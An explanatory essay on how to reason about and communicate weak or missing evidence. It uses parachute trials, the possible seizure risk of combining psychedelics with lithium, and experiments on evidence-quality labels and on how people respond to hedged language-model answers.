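People sometimes treat a lack of evidence as sinister. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses Bayesian reasoning to argue that it should have made Warren less suspicious. Saboteurs might have been biding their time, but a lack of sabotage was even more likely if there were no saboteurs. Similarly,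 anyone who sees a cover-up in the lack of reported injuries from a drug needs to explain why a lack of reports is more likely if the drug is harmful than if it is safe.

### Parachutes and unnecessary trials

The best-known argument for doing without trials is a satirical paper in the medical journal BMJ. Smith and Pell (2003) searched for randomised trials of parachutes, found none, and suggested that the keenest advocates of evidence-based medicine should volunteer for one. Nobody doubts that parachutes work, even though the review was empty, because almost everyone who falls from a plane without one dies, almost everyone with a working one survives, and no other difference between the two groups could account for that.

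*When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) suggests, as a rough threshold, that confounding is unlikely to explain a more than tenfold change in the rate of an outcome, particularly if the change appears quickly in an otherwise stable condition. The same reasoning applies to harms, such as bowel perforation during a colonoscopy.

Few treatments work so obviously that they need no trial. Doctors who say a trial is unnecessary often have only their confidence to go on. In *Most medical practices are not parachutes*, Hayes, Kaestner and colleagues (2018) looked at 35 practices that medical authors had compared to parachutes. Researchers had run or started trials of about two-thirds of them, and only about a quarter of those practices showed a clear benefit.

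Yeh, Valsdottir and colleagues (2018) eventually ran the parachute trial. Twenty-three people jumped an average of 0.6 metres from aircraft parked on the ground, wearing either a parachute or an empty backpack. Nobody in either group died or was badly hurt. People in flight had been much less willing to take part.

The parachute trial left out everyone who needed a parachute, and the psychedelic trials that excluded people with epilepsy did something similar. According to *Do classic psychedelics increase the risk of seizures?*, a summary of the research, those trials also screened participants for other drugs. Their likelihood ratio for someone on lithium is therefore close to 1, meaning they provide little evidence either way about that person's risk.

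### The balance and the weight of evidence

A probability of 10% can summarise a lot of evidence or hardly any. The economist John Maynard Keynes discussed this in *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his 1921 book on probability. The balance of the evidence, meaning how far it favours one conclusion over another, determines the probability. The weight is the amount of relevant evidence. New evidence can raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but it always adds weight. Keynes said he wasn't sure how much the distinction mattered.

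Suppose two drugs each have an estimated 10% chance of causing nausea. For drug A, the estimate comes from 1,000 people, of whom 100 felt sick. For drug B, it is a guess based on similar drugs, which a pharmacologist considers about as good as data on ten people, one of whom felt sick. Researchers then give each drug to 40 more people, and 12 in each group feel sick. The estimate for A becomes 112 out of 1,040, or 10.8%. The estimate for B becomes 13 out of 50, or 26%.

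EA Forum's *Credal resilience* makes the same point with two coins. Somebody has flipped the first coin thousands of times, while the second is untested and might be biased in an unknown direction. A reasonable person could give each coin a 50% chance of landing heads next, but a run of heads should change the estimate only for the untested coin.

Someone who has to choose between A and B before the new results arrive has no obvious reason to prefer either. The weight of evidence becomes important if they can wait, because more information about B could easily change their mind. For the same reason, a funder has good reason to study B first.

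### Substitutes for direct studies

Without direct studies, the prior probability of a risk has to come from indirect evidence. GRADE reviewers would rate this evidence lower because it is indirect, but some kinds are much better than others. The combination of psilocybin and lithium is a useful example because there is a little of every kind of indirect evidence about it.

A mechanism can make a harm plausible before anybody has seen it. Nayak, Gukasyan and colleagues (2021), in *Classic Psychedelic Coadministration with Lithium, but Not Lamotrigine, is Associated with Seizures*, consider several ways that lithium and psychedelics might interact to cause seizures. They doubt that either drug raises the level of the other in the body, because the liver breaks down LSD and psilocybin while the kidneys excrete lithium unchanged. They think the drugs more likely reinforce each other's effects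 on signalling between or inside nerve cells. Psychedelics activate a serotonin receptor called 5-HT2A, which makes the brain's cortex more excitable, and they quieten the locus coeruleus, a part of the brainstem whose activity can protect against seizures.

Another possibility is serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to excess serotonin activity. Many of the people who had seizures also had symptoms that fit it, such as sweating, vomiting and a racing heart, but psychedelics can cause these without it. *Drug–drug interactions involving classic psychedelics* mentions a different idea, that long-term lithium treatment lowers serotonin in the brain and so strengthens the effects of LSD.

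This long list of explanations is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because researchers came up with most of them after hearing about the seizures and could probably have explained the opposite result too. Even a mechanism that everybody accepts can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave drugs such as flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack, because irregular heartbeats predict sudden death and the drugs suppress them. When researchers later ran a large trial, 63 of 755 patients on flecainide or the related drug encainide died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

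Evidence from related drugs is often better. LSD and psilocybin both act mainly through the 5-HT2A receptor, so a reaction between LSD and lithium is a good reason to worry about psilocybin. Research on other psychiatric drugs is more reassuring. *Concomitant use of antidepressants and classic psychedelics*, a review, found ten studies in which people took both kinds of drug together without signs of serotonin toxicity, although 2 of 433 user reports in another study suggested severe serotonin syndrome. But lithium works quite differently from most antidepressants, so the ten studies cast more doubt on serotonin syndrome as the cause of the seizures than on whether the seizures happen.

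### Animal evidence and the mislabelled bottle

The animal evidence on psychedelics and seizures is mixed. *Psilocin, A Psychedelic Drug, Exerts Anticonvulsant Effects Against PTZ- and MES-Induced Seizures* (2025) reports that psilocin, which the body makes from psilocybin, protected mice against seizures. Dolan (2026), in *Surprising new research links LSD-induced brain entropy to seizure protection*, describes similar findings for LSD. But these results are for psychedelics given without lithium. Researchers often give rats lithium before inducing seizures with the drug pilocarpine, because lithium greatly reduces the dose of pilocarpine needed. Pilocarpine acts on different receptors from psychedelics, so this is only a hint that lithium could also make seizures more likely with psychedelics.

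Animal studies can also be wrong in ways that a reader can't detect. In September 2002, George Ricaurte and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported in *Science* that MDMA severely damaged dopamine-producing nerve cells in monkeys and baboons. They had given the animals three injections over six hours to imitate one night of recreational use, and they warned that users might be risking Parkinson's disease later in life.

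The team then failed to repeat the result with other batches of MDMA. They traced the problem to a bottle labelled MDMA that had contained methamphetamine, a drug already known to damage those cells. All but one of the animals had received the wrong drug, and the team retracted the paper a year after publishing it.

There was reason to doubt the paper from the start, because two of the ten animals died soon after the injections. If ordinary doses of MDMA were that dangerous to people, doctors would have noticed the many sudden deaths among its millions of users, even without a study. The absence of such reports was strong evidence that ordinary doses were not that dangerous. The retraction itself isn't evidence that MDMA is safe. It leaves anyone who had relied on the paper with what they had reason to believe before.

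### Individual cases

Case reports have the advantage of being about people who took the drug. The man with epilepsy who had seizures after eating psilocybin mushrooms had a device in his skull to control his epilepsy, and it recorded the seizures. *Case report* describes this as the first electrical confirmation of seizures after a classic psychedelic. The recording rules out the possibility that he only fainted or shook, but he might have had some of the seizures without the mushrooms.

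Other cases involve a second drug. *Psychedelics, epilepsy, and seizures* describes a 16-year-old who had a seizure after taking LSD while on the antidepressant fluoxetine. The LSD, the combination, or another substance on the blotter paper could have caused the seizure.

Anonymous accounts are weaker still. In *Induced a Seizure*, Kris (2006) describes having seizures and spending three days in intensive care after taking LSD while on lithium. Kris had also been taking cough medicine, which had apparently raised the lithium level. The seizures supposedly began within five minutes of taking the LSD, which normally needs at least 20 minutes to have any effect. Either Kris misremembered the timing, which would be understandable, or the LSD wasn't the cause.

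### Lithium and psychedelics in online reports

In August 2020, Nayak and colleagues collected accounts like this one from Reddit and two drug websites, Erowid and Shroomery. They compared people who took a psychedelic while on lithium with people who took one while on lamotrigine, another treatment for bipolar disorder.

| What the report described | With lithium (62 reports) | With lamotrigine (34 reports) |
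|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 29 (47%) | 0 |
| Bad trip without a seizure | 11 (18%) | 0 |
| Stronger psychedelic effects | 12 (19%) | 3 (9%) |
| Weaker effects or none | 5 (8%) | 9 (26%) |
| No change | 5 (8%) | 22 (65%) |

In 39% of the lithium reports, somebody called an ambulance or the person went to hospital. When the researchers left out people who had also taken other psychoactive drugs, the share with seizures rose to 54.5%.

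The 47% isn't the risk of a seizure, because people who wake up in hospital have much more reason to write about it than people who had a pleasant evening. Nobody knows how much more likely those who had a seizure were to post. If they were ten times as likely, the true rate would be about 8%. At 100 times, it would be about 0.9%, and at 1,000 times, about 0.09%.

Selection probably doesn't explain everything, though. One of the researchers told Psychedelic Health (2021) that only about 2% of all reports on Erowid mention the word "seizure". A seizure without lithium is also dramatic, so a preference for dramatic stories can't easily explain why seizures are so much more common in the lithium reports. The comparison is rough because the 2% figure covers only Erowid, while 44 of the 62 lithium reports came from Reddit.

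Lamotrigine is a better comparison, since people with the same illness were posting on the same websites. The difference between 29 of 62 and 0 of 34 is far too large to be due to chance. But lamotrigine is also an epilepsy drug, so it may have prevented some seizures. The selection of reports could also differ between the two drugs. Nayak and colleagues quote one lithium report from a Reddit thread where someone had asked in the title why LSD and lithium cause serotonin syndrome, and a thread like that attracts people who had a bad reaction.

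There is very little evidence on psilocybin itself. Only six of the lithium reports involved psilocybin mushrooms. Two of those six described seizures, compared with none of the ten lamotrigine reports involving mushrooms. If the two reports of seizures were distributed at random among these 16, both would be in the lithium group one time in eight. The case against combining psilocybin with lithium therefore depends mostly on evidence about LSD.

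Someone might start with a 10% probability that lithium makes psychedelics much more likely to cause seizures, and judge these reports five times as likely if that is true as if it is false. Their probability would then rise to about 36%. In Keynes's terms, this estimate has little weight, and one decent study could change it a lot.

That study may be some way off. Researchers no longer always exclude people with bipolar disorder from psilocybin trials. Downey, Szigeti and colleagues (2026) gave the drug to such patients in *An Open-Label, Dose-Escalation Trial of Psilocybin-Assisted Therapy for Bipolar II Depression*. But they were testing a treatment for depression, and only 14 people took part. Even if all 14 had been on lithium and none had a seizure, the true seizure rate could have been as high as 19%.

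Official warnings can make the evidence look stronger than it is. A February 2026 guide in Psychiatric Times calls lithium "perhaps the most critical drug-drug interaction to consider with psilocybin". New Mexico's Medical Psilocybin Advisory Board lists lithium as its "highest concern" and puts lamotrigine in a lower tier. In Oregon, where adults can legally take psilocybin under supervision, the Oregon Health Authority's *Client Information Form* (2025) must ask clients whether they have taken lithium in the last 30 days. These warnings are sensible, but all three are probably based on much the same reports, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

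### Why avoidance can be reasonable on weak evidence

Nayak and colleagues call their own data low-quality evidence and still advise people on lithium not to take psychedelics. These positions are consistent because the right decision depends on the stakes as well as the probability. If someone thinks a seizure would be 100 times as bad as a psychedelic session would be good, they should decline when the chance of a seizure is above 1%. The true rate would be well above 1% if people who had seizures were ten times as likely to post as people who didn't, and just below it if they were 100 times as likely. Most people would also lose little by skipping the session, while a seizure can be fatal.

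Osimani (2013), in *Hunting Side Effects and Explaining Them*, distinguishes inferring a drug's side effects from inferring its benefits, and asks whether the usual ranking of evidence should be reversed for side effects. Reversing it would go too far for anyone who wants to know how large a risk is, because a rate can't be calculated from anecdotes. But a doctor who waited for randomised trials before warning patients on lithium about psilocybin would probably never warn them, because it would be hard to justify giving such patients psilocybin to see whether they have seizures.

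Whether a rumour or weak suspicion is reason enough to avoid a drug depends on the harm that going without it could do. A pregnant woman who gives up paracetamol may be left with a fever or severe pain, so a weak suspicion about autism is a much worse reason to avoid it than a weak suspicion about seizures is to skip a psychedelic session.

For the same reason, the drug to avoid is the psychedelic, not the lithium. Lithium prevents relapses of bipolar disorder and probably suicides, and people who stop it abruptly are at high risk of relapse. Tapering off lithium before taking a psychedelic might reduce the risk of a seizure, but Nayak and colleagues say there is too little information to recommend it. A person who stops lithium so that they can answer "no" to a question about the last 30 days would be exchanging a poorly measured risk of seizure for a risk of relapse that psychiatrists know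 well.

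## How do people read statements about weak or missing evidence?

People who aren't told how good the evidence for a health claim is tend to assume it is fairly good. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) showed 2,140 US adults an infographic that gave the chance of COVID-19 infection or transmission as 16% without eye protection and 5.5% with it. Everyone saw the same numbers, but the label describing the quality of the evidence varied.

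In one experiment, 949 people saw the label "high" or "low". A later experiment with another 1,191 people added a group with no label. The table gives participants' average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | "Low" quality | No label | "High" quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| Perceived effectiveness of eye protection | 4.11 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| Likelihood of wearing it in busy places | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.72 |

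Compared with no label, a "low" label reduced trust by 0.25 standard deviations and perceived effectiveness by 0.19. These effects are small. For trust, a random person who saw no label would be more trusting than a random person who saw "low" about 57% of the time.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that people treated unlabelled evidence as if it were high quality, because responses to unlabelled and "high" evidence didn't differ significantly. This probably overstates the result a little. The unlabelled averages for trust and effectiveness are about two-thirds of the way from "low" to "high", so people may have assumed the evidence was decent but not excellent. The researchers also suggest that people may start from a neutral assumption and react more strongly to "low" than to "high". In either case, leaving out a low rating makes the claim look stronger than it is.

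GRADE now prefers the phrase "certainty of evidence" to "quality of evidence". The choice of phrase made no difference to participants' trust, perceived effectiveness or intentions, although they found "quality" slightly easier to understand.

### Explanations that barely changed the verdict

A one-word label is easy to notice, but it doesn't tell readers what is wrong with the evidence. Büchter, Betsch and colleagues tested fuller explanations in *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public* (2020). They recruited 2,099 members of the German public, randomly assigned 1,727 of them to one of eight summaries, and analysed 1,588 answers to the main question. Participants imagined having tinnitus that several treatments had failed to relieve, then read about an invented drug, Oroxil, whose effect was the same in every summary.

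| What the summary told readers | "Proven" to help | "May possibly help" | Unclear or unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies show that Oroxil can reduce tinnitus | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| Studies indicate that it may | 11% | 51% | 38% |
| It may, but more research is needed | 10% | 53% | 37% |
| It may, but the company has not published every study | 12% | 51% | 37% |
| It may, but the studies covered only people exposed to loud noise at work | 6% | 57% | 37% |
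| It may, but the studies were small | 8% | 52% | 40% |
| Small studies and unpublished studies | 9% | 56% | 35% |
| Small studies, unpublished studies and only people exposed to noise | 6% | 47% | 47% |

Changing "show" to "indicate" had no significant effect, and neither did the type of problem. Readers thought less of the drug when the summary listed three problems than when it listed two (P = 0.04), but the difference between three problems and one was not significant. Average willingness to take Oroxil stayed between 3.20 and 3.34 on a five-point scale.

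Chance could explain much of the apparent contradiction with Schneider and colleagues. With about 190 people reading each summary, a trial would miss an effect of d = 0.19 slightly more than half the time. Readers also seem to have noticed at least one of the problems. Those who learned that the studies were small rated the body of evidence about a third of a standard deviation lower than those who read only that more research was needed, although they didn't think much less of the drug.

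The answer options may also have hidden some of the effect. A reader who fully believed that Oroxil helps some patients could still choose "may possibly help", because it might not help them personally. That would explain why only 15% chose "proven" even when the summary stated that studies show an effect. Büchter and colleagues suspect that the public doesn't distinguish the size of an effect from the quality of the evidence for it, but their question doesn't clearly distinguish them either.

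They suggest that writers could state the quality of the evidence before the result, or call an effect "unclear" whenever the evidence is of low or very low certainty. Stating the quality first seems worth trying. Calling all such effects "unclear" would be simple, but it would leave out which way the weak evidence points. A person on lithium who asks about psilocybin would read "unclear" whether there were dozens of seizure reports or none.

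### Do readers understand how uncertain the evidence is?

*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) tested understanding more directly, with 543 Americans and 452 Norwegians who didn't regularly wear glasses. Participants read about a real trial of whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19, then answered how sure people could be about the benefit. The evidence for a benefit had low certainty, so the researchers counted "mixed but more unsure than sure" as correct.

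Some summaries described the certainty of the evidence in GRADE's terms, some used plainer words such as "not very confident", and some did not mention it. The table covers only the summaries that gave no margin of error.

| Measure | No explicit wording | GRADE wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct about certainty, United States | 21% | 33% | 37% |
| Correct about certainty, Norway | 42% | 42% | 53% |
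| Agreed that not enough is known to be sure, United States | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| Agreed that not enough is known to be sure, Norway | 81% | 79% | 82% |

Across both countries, plain wording multiplied the odds of a correct answer about certainty by 1.82 (95% interval 1.16 to 2.88). The benefit of GRADE wording was less clear. Norwegians may have done better without an explicit statement on certainty because the translators rendered "may reduce" as "can possibly reduce". If so, the extra word in the main sentence helped readers about as much as a separate statement on certainty.

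Most American participants still gave the wrong answer in every version. The scoring is harsh, though, because it treats "very unsure" and "very sure" as equally wrong, even though someone deciding whether to take a drug is usually safer being wrongly unsure than wrongly sure. The American figures also leave out a quarter of the people randomly assigned, mostly because of the study's quality checks.

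Adding a margin of error had mixed results. About 27% of those who saw it understood that glasses might slightly reduce or slightly increase the risk. But when it appeared alongside the plain wording, correct answers about overall certainty fell from 37% to 28% in the United States and from 53% to 37% in Norway, as more people chose "very unsure". People who saw both had read two reasons for doubt instead of one.

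None of the wordings improved understanding of the evidence on harm. The summaries told readers that glasses probably don't cause important harms, such as a serious fall. Only 31% of Americans and 14% of Norwegians understood how certain this was. The English version mentioned that glasses could cause a fall by reducing vision, but the Norwegian version didn't. Readers may have relied on whether the harm sounded plausible, which would be a problem for drug interactions that most people have never heard of.

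Readers also often misinterpret probability words. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked American volunteers to estimate the probabilities that sentences from IPCC reports were meant to convey. Readers typically took "very likely" to mean much less than the official 90%, and their estimates varied widely. Letting them consult the official definitions helped little. Printing the numerical range next to the word worked better, as a later study in 24 countries also found.

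Writers who use "likely" or "may" in GRADE's sense therefore can't count on a glossary to convey that meaning. A number next to the word would help readers understand the probability of a side effect, but "low certainty" has no agreed number. The nearest equivalent is to give the reason for the rating, such as "only 30 people took part".

### Trust in a claim and trust in its source

Readers can trust a number less without thinking any worse of the person who reported it, though doctors and officials sometimes worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, measured trust in the numbers and trust in their source separately in four online experiments with 4,249 people.

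In the first experiment, some participants read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other versions covered tigers in India and global temperature, and later experiments covered migration. The table gives the pooled effects, in standard deviations, of ranges and explicit verbal statements compared with giving no uncertainty.

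| Outcome | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range barely reduced trust in the source. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, a follow-up with two studies, also found that a vague verbal statement reduced trust in the information more than a range did. The verbal statement reduced trust in the source in only one of the studies.

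The verbal statement also gave readers less information. The unemployment range was only about 5% either side of the estimate, but "somewhat higher or lower" could mean 5% or 30%. Readers can reasonably trust a number less when they aren't told how wrong it might be.

However, readers don't always make good use of a range. In another of the experiments, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Adding the range hardly changed their trust in the number, although the true fall could have been less than a sixth of the estimate. Writing the same uncertainty as "±99,000" did reduce trust. Halving or doubling the width of a range hardly changed how uncertain people thought the number was. High trust in a number with a range therefore doesn't show that readers understood the range.

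Adding a single hedging word, such as "estimated" or "around", made no detectable difference to how uncertain the numbers seemed. In a test with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, an unemployment rate seemed slightly more uncertain when written as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" than as "3.9%", and trust didn't fall significantly.

Writers can follow the advice to give a range when researchers have tried to measure a harm, even if the researchers saw no cases, but not when nobody has tested the drug combination.

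Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, tested whole messages instead of single sentences. In April 2021, 1,959 unvaccinated British adults read either a persuasive message about COVID-19 vaccines, adapted from the National Health Service website, or a balanced one. The balanced message presented vaccination as a choice, gave trial results and side-effect rates, said that nobody knew how long immunity would last, and corrected some common misunderstandings.

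Average trust was 5.28 out of 7 for the persuasive message and 5.39 for the balanced one. These results were almost five times as likely if the messages didn't differ in trustworthiness as if they did. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, is evidence of little or no difference.

In a similar experiment on nuclear power with 1,034 people, readers trusted the balanced message more (4.92 compared with 4.70), and they also trusted the people who produced it more. In both experiments, the gain in trust came mainly from readers who began with neutral or negative views. This is encouraging for anyone writing for drug users who distrust official warnings, but Kerr and colleagues tested only messages in favour of vaccines and nuclear power, not warnings.

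Their result also doesn't show that one can admit to weak evidence without lowering trust. The vaccine message described large clinical trials, so being open about the evidence meant revealing that much of it was good. When Schneider and colleagues told readers that the evidence was poor, readers trusted the information less, as they should have.

People can trust someone more when that person admits a weakness. The review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which students read news articles about cancer research. The students trusted the scientists more when the scientists acknowledged the limits of their own study, and did not see them as less expert.

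### When people change their decisions

The clearest effects on decisions come from experiments in which people had to choose between two drugs. Schwartz and Woloshin's *Communicating uncertainty about benefits and harms of pharmaceutical products* describes a trial they published in 2011. Participants chose between drugs with the same benefits and side effects, one approved that year and the other eight years earlier. Among those given no explanation, 66% picked the new drug, compared with 47% of those who read that rare but serious side effects may emerge once more people have used a new drug.

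Participants also chose between a drug that lowered cholesterol and reduced heart attacks and one that had only been shown to lower cholesterol. The share choosing the drug that reduced heart attacks rose from 59% to 71% when the researchers added that nobody knew whether the other drug would help patients feel better or live longer. Both explanations covered what the gap in the evidence could mean for readers. Readers have to work that out for themselves when they see "more research is needed", one of the phrases that had little effect in the tinnitus trial.

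Many people need an explanation of what FDA approval means. In a national survey, about 40% of US adults wrongly believed that the FDA approves only extremely effective drugs or only drugs without serious side effects. Schwartz and Woloshin estimate that about 450 people are typically studied before a drug is approved. Even if all 450 took the drug and none suffered a particular injury, the rule of three implies that the injury could still occur in about 1 in 150 people who take it.

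Doctors don't reliably tell patients about gaps in the evidence. According to *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices*, fewer than half of physicians reported telling patients when the FDA had approved a drug because it improved a surrogate measure, such as cholesterol, rather than patients' health. At least a third didn't consider this relevant.

The effect of statements about weak evidence on decisions varies greatly between experiments. In one of Schneider and colleagues' experiments, the "low" label made people less willing to wear eye protection than the "high" label did (d = 0.18), but the other experiment found no significant difference. In Norway, 23% of those who read no explicit statement about certainty would have worn or recommended glasses during a surge of COVID-19. Three of the four versions with explicit wording lowered this by 14 to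 19 percentage points. In the United States, the corresponding figure was 36%, and it was about 21 points lower among readers who saw both explicit wording and a margin of error.

The alternatives people had probably explain part of this. Someone who learns that a new drug has a short record can choose the older one, and someone who doubts that glasses prevent infection can leave them off. The imaginary tinnitus patients had already tried several treatments, so an uncertain drug may still have looked better than nothing. Kerr and colleagues found no difference in willingness to be vaccinated, but readers of the persuasive message about a new nuclear power plant supported the plant more, even though they trusted the message less.

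Most of these experiments concern evidence for a benefit, where doubt usually makes people more cautious. Doubt about a harm could make them less cautious. If calling the evidence "low-quality" makes eye protection seem less effective, it might also make a drug interaction seem less dangerous, and more people might risk it. A warning about psilocybin and lithium should therefore explain that the size of the danger is uncertain and that weak evidence doesn't show it is small.

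Labels can also leave unclear whether an unstudied effect is a possible benefit or a possible harm. FDA approved the weight-loss drug Belviq on condition that the company ran a long trial of its effects on the heart. Similar drugs had left the market because they damaged heart valves or caused events such as heart attacks. But the label stated only that Belviq's effect on cardiovascular illness and death "has not been established". A reader could easily have taken this to mean that nobody had yet proved a benefit to the heart. Schwartz and Woloshin would have told readers that FDA required the trial because it was concerned that the drug might increase cardiovascular harm.

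Researchers eventually found no increase in heart attacks or strokes, but they found slightly more cancers, and the company withdrew Belviq in 2020 at the FDA's request. The clearer warning would still have been right at approval, when nobody knew how the trial would turn out.

In *The language of evidence*, a set of slides for editors, Salisbury (2021) points out a similar fault in the phrase "trials are needed to establish the safety of" a product, which implies that the trials will find the product safe. "Trials are needed to find out whether it is safe" avoids the problem.

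### The two meanings of "no evidence"

On 24 April 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) advised governments against giving "immunity passports" to people who had recovered from COVID-19, saying there was "currently no evidence" that people with antibodies were protected from a second infection. The statement was accurate because, as the same document explained, no study had yet tested this. But people who saw only that statement could conclude that recovery gave no protection.

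WHO repeated the statement on Twitter, where it caused concern. WHO soon clarified that it expected most infected people to develop some protection, but didn't yet know how much or for how long. This described the evidence far better. About a year later, a large study of British hospital staff found that a previous infection reduced the risk of another by more than 80% over several months.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Phrase "No Evidence" Is A Red Flag For Bad Science Communication* argues that journalists use the phrase both for plausible claims that nobody has checked and for claims they are confident are false. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, headlines reported "no evidence" that the virus spread through the air. Later headlines reported "no evidence" that vaccines cause miscarriage. A reader who remembers that the virus did turn out to spread through the air has some reason to doubt the reassurance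 about vaccines.

Readers who mistake a missing study for a negative result can err in either direction. "No evidence of protection" could make readers of the WHO statement too pessimistic about immunity, while "no evidence of harm" could make someone too relaxed about an untested drug.

Even after a trial has been done, readers can confuse "no evidence of an effect" with evidence of no effect. Burton illustrates this in a Cochrane UK blog post with an imaginary tablet for seeing in the dark.

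The phrase "no evidence" can also hint at a conclusion. Salisbury cites "no evidence to support a beneficial effect of polyjuice potion", which suggests a benefit even if there are no studies. Salisbury's slides also define "no evidence" as "no studies", but readers can't tell whether a particular writer uses it that way.

Astral Codex Ten recommends writing "no evidence either way" when nobody has investigated a claim, and saying plainly that scientists think a claim is false when they do. The first phrase works well for unstudied questions, but it would be wrong for paracetamol and autism, where researchers have plenty of evidence and disagree about what it means. It would also be wrong for psilocybin with lithium, because the seizure reports are weak evidence but point towards harm.

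None of the experiments above tested whether readers take "no evidence of harm" to mean "safe" or "untested". The research on arguments from ignorance suggests that this depends on who is speaking. People who assume that a health agency has checked every drug may therefore be reassured when it reports "no evidence of harm", even if nobody has studied the drug in question.

### Gaps and disagreements

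*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* distinguishes "deficient" uncertainty (a known gap in knowledge) from "consensus" uncertainty (disagreement between people or sources of data). An unstudied question involves deficient uncertainty, while a contested risk involves consensus uncertainty. The Institute of Medicine's *Characterizing and Communicating Uncertainty in the Assessment of Benefits and Risks* (2014), which summarises a workshop on drug approval, advises telling the public what is known, what researchers are still studying and what is unknown. A contested risk doesn't fit neatly into these categories, since researchers may have studied it for decades.

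The experiments on health evidence described here don't compare how people respond to scarce or poor evidence with how they respond to conflicting evidence. The "low" label used by Schneider and colleagues could describe a few poor studies or many that disagree. Büchter and colleagues gave readers three reasons for doubt, but conflicting results were not among them. Holst and colleagues summarised a single trial, so there were no other results for it to conflict with.

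In a 2020 review of science communication on other subjects, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that disagreement between experts usually had negative effects on audiences, such as lower belief or credibility, while numerical error ranges usually had positive effects or none. Kerr and colleagues also mention experiments in which conflicting or changing information made a message or its source less credible. If the same is true of drugs, people may trust an honest account of a dispute less than an admission that nobody has done a study, even though the disputed question has more evidence.

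A trial could test how people read these statements by describing one invented drug in three ways. Some readers would learn that nobody had studied a possible harm, some that good studies of it had conflicting results, and some that large studies had found no sign of it. The researchers should ask how likely the harm seemed as well as whether readers would take the drug, because people might refuse it for different reasons in each group. They should also ask if a pharmacist could look up whether the drug causes the harm, since a reader in the first group who expects the pharmacist to find a study has not understood that there isn't one.

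## How do people respond when a language model hedges?

Language models can write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a reader who doesn't know the subject has little to go on except how confident the answer sounds. A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" is useful if it leads readers to accept fewer wrong answers while still accepting right ones, rather than just making them more suspicious of both.

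Researchers measure trust by asking people to rate the model, and reliance by counting how often people accept its answers. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. A fall in trust doesn't show that people have become better at spotting errors.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot and presented as coming from an invented AI search engine. Four answers were right and four were wrong. For two groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). Everyone could search the web.

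| Measure | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Willingness to rely on the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | Not asked |

First-person hedges made people significantly more accurate, but the smaller gain from impersonal hedges could have been chance. People who answered without AI were at least as accurate as any other group, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

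The next table separates right answers from wrong ones within the two groups that saw hedges.

| Answers accepted | First-person group, no hedge | First-person group, hedge | Impersonal group, no hedge | Impersonal group, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 56% | 48% | 67% | 52% |
| Right answers | 92% | 89% | 95% | 83% |

Both hedges lowered acceptance of wrong answers more than of right ones, but the impersonal hedge also lowered acceptance of right answers by 12 points. This part of the analysis was exploratory and the margins of error are wide, so the difference between the two wordings is uncertain. First-person hedges may also have affected how people judged answers without hedges. People who saw first-person hedges accepted 56% of the unhedged wrong answers, compared with 67% among people who never saw a hedge.

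The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than others. Readers' greater caution still helped because the AI was wrong so often. If an AI is wrong on a share e of questions, these figures imply that a first-person hedge adds 8.4e percentage points to readers' accuracy when the AI is wrong and subtracts 3.0(1 − e) when it is right, so it helps only if e is above about 26%. If the AI were right 95% of the time, hedging every answer would make readers about 2 points less accurate. People might react differently to a better AI, but this is a good reason to doubt that hedging every answer helps.

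### Confidence, length and what readers can do about doubt

Readers are poor at inferring how likely a model is to be right, even when the model's own probabilities contain useful information. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people answers and explanations from three models that are now old, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with each model's internal confidence, which is the probability the model assigned to its answer. Participants couldn't see this probability.

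The researchers found two gaps between the models' confidence and readers' confidence. The calibration gap is the difference in how well each matched the models' accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, readers mostly thought the models were more accurate than they were. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each distinguished right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one 75–78% of the time, but readers' confidence was higher for it only 59–60% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%.

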